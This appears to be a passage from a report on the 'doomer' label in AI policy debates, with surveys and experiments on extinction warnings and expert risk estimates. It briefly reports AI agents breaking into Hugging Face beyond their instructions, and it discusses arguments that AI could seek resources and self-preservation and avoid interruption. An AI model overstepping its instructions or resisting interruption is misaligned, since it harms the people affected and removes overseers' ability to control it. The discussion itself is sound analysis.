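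The complaint that incumbents would benefit fails to distinguish between two kinds of rule. Expensive tests and licences favour companies that can already afford them. A limit on how fast the most advanced models improve should favour companies that are behind, and DoNews suspects Musk's motives for supporting Amodei because Musk's lab is trying to catch up. At the same conference, Musk proposed that leading labs test one another's models before release. His plan would give rivals a say in each other's launches and leave smaller companies out. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed outside evaluators and deliberate pacing, but warned that a handful of companies must not control the oversight. Someone can share his concern and still think the danger is real, so worrying about regulatory capture does not necessarily mean denying the danger.

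Critics who call the evidence speculative often mention OpenAI's early alarm over GPT-2. The comparison is weaker now because current systems can run code, use tools and work in groups, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The attack shows that agents can do serious harm outside their instructions, but the claim that a later system would kill everyone still rests on argument.

The psychologist Steven Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that intelligence is the ability to reach goals and doesn't bring with it a wish to dominate. The usual reply is that a system could seek resources and avoid interruption without such a wish, because both would help it reach almost any goal. People can judge both arguments without deciding what sort of person makes them.

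A DoNews column argues, less convincingly, that if debate can solve a problem, that problem could never really have ended humanity within decades. But governments have reduced the risk of nuclear war by negotiating, and that doesn't mean nuclear war was never dangerous.

### Two unlike targets, and critics of both

People use "doomer" both for those who want to keep building AI and for those who want to stop. Dossier's use of the word would include both Amodei, who says that pacing doesn't mean halting, and David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. Krueger told The Indian Express that regulation was not enough and called for "an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development".

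The objections apply differently to Amodei and Krueger. Regulatory capture is a reasonable suspicion about Amodei, whose company would operate under the rules he proposes. It makes little sense against Krueger, who campaigns for a policy that would stop the leading companies' main work. The fear of losing to China applies more to Krueger, although he asks for an international moratorium rather than an American one. Calling both men "doomers" lets a critic hold Amodei's financial interests against Krueger and Krueger's proposed ban against Amodei.

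In the 2024 campaign over SB 1047, OpenAI was on the same side as the bill's fiercest opponents, and the "doomers" were mostly academics, campaigners and a state senator. Two years later, critics were using the word against OpenAI's chief executive.

Some critics who focus on AI's present harms reject both groups. When thousands of people signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that it left out present harms, such as the exploitation of workers. They called for rules on transparency and accountability. That year Gebru and Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping philosophies, including effective altruism. They believe these philosophies underlie both the hope for superintelligence and the fear of it.

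Torres uses language as hostile as anything from the Pentagon. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), Torres calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and Anthropic "basically an EA organization". But Torres wants the AI race brought under control, and in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) hopes the Democrats elected in November will do it. So readers can't tell from an attack on effective altruists whether the speaker wants more regulation or less.

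In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) argues that it suits technology executives when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. Both the "doomer" label and the founders' accounts of their own fears encourage that discussion. A law on outside testing would bind Altman regardless of how he felt about AI.

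### Money, China and petrol prices

None of these fights shows that the label decided the outcome. Large companies had money at stake in all of them, and most also involved rivalry with China, so the label's effect can't be separated from these other influences.

The timing of one White House decision suggests that rivalry with China and business pressure could block a safety measure without a new dispute about doomers. According to DoNews, in May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order requiring a 90-day government safety review of frontier models. Sacks called him that day to say it would slow American companies and could make the country lose the race with China. Musk, Zuckerberg and other executives also called, and Trump dropped the order. In June he asked companies to share their most advanced models voluntarily before release. This was months before Amodei's September essay and the "hoax"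 call.

Spending alone didn't decide the outcomes either. Bores lost although his allies outspent Leading the Future, and Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to".

The Democrats won the midterms in a landslide that had several causes. Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results* attributes it to frustration with the economy and to the war against Iran, which had sharply raised petrol prices, and the Democrats' leader in the House said they had won on affordability. AI also played some part. In an exit poll cited by Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local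 ballot measures. HR News had reported before the election that voters didn't rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. These findings can both be true, because people will agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, even if they wouldn't have raised it themselves. Much of the anger was about electricity bills and jobs, so the election wasn't a vote on extinction or doomers.

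Scott Wiener, whose bill had failed two years earlier amid talk of delusional think-tanks, ran for Congress that November. He was leading when UA.News reported the results, and Public First had given $3 million to a committee that supported him.

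## Surveys and experiments on warnings, messengers and labels

Lobbying fights and election campaigns combine warnings and insults with heavy spending, so it is hard to tell what effect the words have. Researchers can test this by showing different words to randomly assigned groups, though they usually measure only questionnaire answers given minutes later. They have used this method to test the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. The evidence on messengers, and on labels such as "doomer", is less direct.

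### The distraction claim

Two days after Amodei published his essay on slowing down, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that warnings of extinction give the industry a "highly convenient" excuse for ignoring the damage AI already does, whether or not the executives believe the warnings. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* makes a similar case using Lavender, a system that did harm while under human control. According to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli army used it to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza.

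The complaint goes back at least to 2023, when a *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead. Hanna and Bender, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, wanted research and policy to stay focused on not using the technology to hurt people.

### What headlines do to readers

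For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as an existential threat, a second read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

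Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The *P* value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the *P* values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some would probably have seemed true by chance.

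| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
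| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Six of the seven figures for immediate harm are positive, although only the one from Study 1 is clearly different from zero. If the headlines had distracted readers, the figures should be negative.

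The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which had a *P* value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall did not appear in Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one picked at random. Study 3's unadjusted *P* value of 0.45 implies that the true effect was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely.

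Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that extinction stories make people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about the immediate effect of reading a few headlines, but months of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants also didn't have to choose between the dangers when rating them. They could give both nine out of ten, but in daily life, time spent reading about extinction leaves less time for reading about biased hiring software.

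### What the public already thinks

Polls show that Americans are generally gloomy about AI. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) reports Pew Research figures in which 16 per cent of Americans expected AI to be good for society, 40 per cent bad, and 31 per cent equal amounts of both, while 13 per cent weren't sure. The Nation quotes the data scientist David Shor's finding that 64 per cent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". Because of the word "could", someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent might still agree. Neither question measures trust in AI companies or their leaders. Someone who expects AI to be harmful might trust Amodei because he admits the danger, or distrust him because he is building the technology anyway.

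Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a lasting public movement because people are reluctant to think about death, struggle to grasp exponential growth, and find nothing in the scenario that relates to their own lives. They report that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and support this with tests of real messages.

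If they are right, present harms are more likely to distract the public from extinction than the other way round. Their argument also weakens the charge that extinction warnings are marketing aimed at ordinary customers, because a company that wanted to hold the public's attention would do better to talk about jobs.

### Legislators and research money

Experiments on readers don't settle whether extinction talk distracts institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against simple distraction in individuals but doesn't answer questions about political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

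Institutions have to divide limited money and time, which survey participants don't. Suppose a foundation with $10 million for AI research moves $3 million from work on biased algorithms to work on loss of control. Its staff could be as worried about bias as before, but researchers on bias would have $3 million less. A legislature also has a limited number of days for hearings, and a few executives with access to legislators may influence how it uses them far more than thousands of newspaper readers do.

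Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction claim as a formal argument. On this argument, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives come to dominate debates about policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
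- AI companies get to frame public discussion around future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their bills on AI that doesn't exist yet.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but they were already rich and powerful, and executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have typically used such influence to play down risks. On legislation, they cite California, where in 2024 Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks.

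They find the distraction argument "largely unsupported" but accept that some trade-offs may be real. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data addresses a present harm but might do nothing to prevent extinction.

Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The paper's reasoning is still useful, especially about cause and effect, but it mostly shows that critics haven't proved their case, not that they are wrong. The Californian example is also dated, since Newsom signed SB 53, a law about catastrophic risks, a year later.

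Events since then give the distraction claim little support. The state AI bills of 2025 dealt with immediate subjects such as faked images and hiring. Lennard worried that talk of doom would draw attention away from data centres. Less than two months later, in November 2026, voters rejected them almost everywhere they were on the ballot. But those voters had a particular building to oppose, and people harmed by biased software seldom do. A proper test would track hearings, bills and grants over several years and compare places where extinction became a political issue early with places where it became one late.

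### Who delivers the warning

People tend to trust testimony that seems to go against the speaker's interests. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken gave participants a speech in favour of protecting the environment, along with information about the speaker or the audience. Participants who were told that the speaker had a business background, or was addressing business people, expected the opposite message. When the speech defied that expectation, they thought the speaker less biased and found the speech more persuasive.

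Eagly and her co-authors distinguished two reasons for discounting what someone says. In *knowledge bias*, a speaker's background gives them a distorted view of the facts. In *reporting bias*, the speaker knows the facts but tells the audience what it wants to hear. Listeners could suspect that an AI founder's views are distorted by a career spent among people who think superintelligence is close, or that the founder is saying whatever will impress investors.

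The effect depends on what the listener expects. Someone who expects a chief executive to praise his product will hear an extinction warning as an admission against interest and should take it more seriously, while a listener who already suspects that alarm sells AI will hear a sales pitch and feel confirmed in that suspicion. The 1978 experiment can help predict these reactions, but it can't show which listener has understood the founder correctly.

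A founder's warning should be most convincing when the audience would rather not hear it. Anthropic's warning to investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue should therefore be more credible than a warning to people who are already worried. But investors may discount it too, because companies routinely list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that the executives feel as personally endangered as their words imply. She told The Irish Times, in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), that many of them may overestimate how safe their fortunes and bunkers make them. She compared them to bankers before the 2008 financial crisis, who risked other people's lives more than their own.

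Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is an easier case, because he left before his equity had vested. Fortune (2026) counts it as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the frontier labs since 2023. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Fortune suggests that Coxon's warning stood out partly because his senior colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes the reaction as strange, because Coxon was a 27-year-old junior researcher who said nothing new. It attributes the reaction to an assumption that the people who build a technology must know best.

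People may have believed Coxon because he had given something up, a senior colleague agreed with him, or he had worked on the technology. He also spoke up weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. We can't tell from one viral post how much each of these mattered.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran an experiment that comes closer to testing messengers. As part of a survey of 111 AI experts, he randomly gave each participant one of four texts:

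- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who later testified for Musk
- a warning about several technologies by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, for comparison

Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, and concern rose slightly overall, but the effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large difference. The texts also differed in style, argument and author, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown whether the messenger mattered. A better experiment would give everyone the same paragraph but attribute it to a founder,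 an academic with no stake, or an employee who had resigned.

### What a label does

Field mentions "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of tribal name-calling, but he didn't test how the words affect readers. Experiments on other labels give some idea of what to expect.

In 2016 the psychologist Michael Wood tested whether calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" makes people believe it less. He had 150 online participants judge a list of historical and speculative claims, which he called "conspiracy theories" for some people and "ideas" for others. In a second experiment, 802 people read an invented news story about a political scandal that described the same accusations as either "corruption allegations" or "conspiracy theories". The label made no significant difference to belief in either experiment, which surprised him. He suggested that films have made conspiracy theories seem romantic,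 or that people now use the phrase so loosely that it has lost its force.

Bashir and colleagues (2013) found that participants tended to see feminists and environmentalists as eccentric and militant. In one study, people read an article on climate change and were less inclined to adopt the greener habits it recommended if its author sounded like a typical environmentalist. They were also less willing to associate with such a person.

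Nobody in these experiments read about AI, so applying the results to "doomer" is inference. Wood's results suggest that the word might not change how dangerous people think AI is. The activist studies suggest that it might still make them reluctant to sign a petition or support a bill if that meant joining the "doomers". The word would then weaken the movement without persuading people that AI is safe, which might be enough for an opponent of regulation.

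The comparison may not hold. Wood attached his label to claims, whereas "doomer" usually describes a person, as the activist stereotypes do. But Bashir and colleagues described how an activist behaved, which gives readers much more to dislike than a single word does. The effect may also depend on who uses the word, since a reader who distrusts David Sacks might think better of anyone he calls a doomer. Wood also suggested that overuse weakens a label, which could apply here because by autumn 2026 people were using "doomer" for both Yudkowsky and Altman.

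### How common the worry is among experts

Calling someone a doomer can imply that their fears are unusual. Some of the best evidence on this comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 of them, using several versions of a question about extinction. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a version about the probability of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. At least half therefore gave 5 per cent or more, and some much higher estimates raised the mean.

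In the survey of 1,580 researchers that Alexander cites, more than half gave at least 10 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 5 per cent. Differences in wording might explain the discrepancy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median forecasts for advanced AI differed by more than 69 years depending on whether they were asked about machines able to do most human professions or about the automation of labour. It also warns that surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

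Results can depend even more on who answers than on how the question is worded. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to nearly the same question. They had chosen to attend, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also notes that they picked from ranges instead of writing a number and answered more than two years after the earlier respondents.

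The Irish Times reports much lower estimates from 89 *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records of prediction. AI experts in the same study, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave higher figures. The table compares these groups, though they weren't all estimating the same event.

| Group | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
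| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same question | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| 89 superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median about 3% |
| 89 superforecasters | AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | Median 2.1% |
| AI experts in the same study | AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | Median about 12% |
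| Nine "expert forecasters", 2023 | AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 | 30.5% |

Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closest, but that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". These views are hard to reconcile, because if everyone is clueless, there is no reason to prefer an estimate of 0.38 per cent to one of 30.5 per cent. Superforecasters have shown they can predict ordinary events, but it is unclear how far that skill extends to an event with no precedent.

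*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The models learned from human writing, including plenty of discussion of p(doom), so their answers add little independent evidence.

Field tried to find out why experts disagree so much. He reported how far his participants agreed with common claims about AI, rather than their p(doom) figures. Their answers fell roughly into two outlooks. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and believed that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved. Others expected advanced AI to develop its own drives, including self-preservation.

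People who knew more AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent thought people could always switch AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them. That may be true for some people, but those who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. The link was weak for *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Familiarity with it correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, explaining only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

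Overall, 77 per cent of Field's participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. "Doomer" would be a poor description of this group, although they take the risks seriously. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, so the 77 per cent could be too high.

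In Field's survey, people who worked in industry were the most inclined to think the risks overstated, and safety researchers by far the least. One would expect the opposite if fear of AI were mainly commercially motivated, but fewer than twenty of his participants came from industry, and most AI companies aren't frontier labs. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities, 20 of whom named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. In these interviews, the academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that such automation would lead to explosive growth.

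Lab researchers may take the idea more seriously because they see unreleased systems, because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to join a frontier lab, or because it is flattering to think that their work could change history. Interviews can't separate these explanations. Krueger campaigns for a moratorium on frontier AI, so he isn't a neutral interviewer, though the lab researchers have an interest in avoiding one.

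Experts who fear catastrophe don't necessarily worry most about extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants chose, from 24 areas of AI risk, the three that worried them most for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5, disinformation with 22.1 and dangerous capabilities in AI systems with 21.6. A researcher might therefore give extinction a 5 per cent chance, the median in AI Impacts' survey, and still worry more about disinformation.
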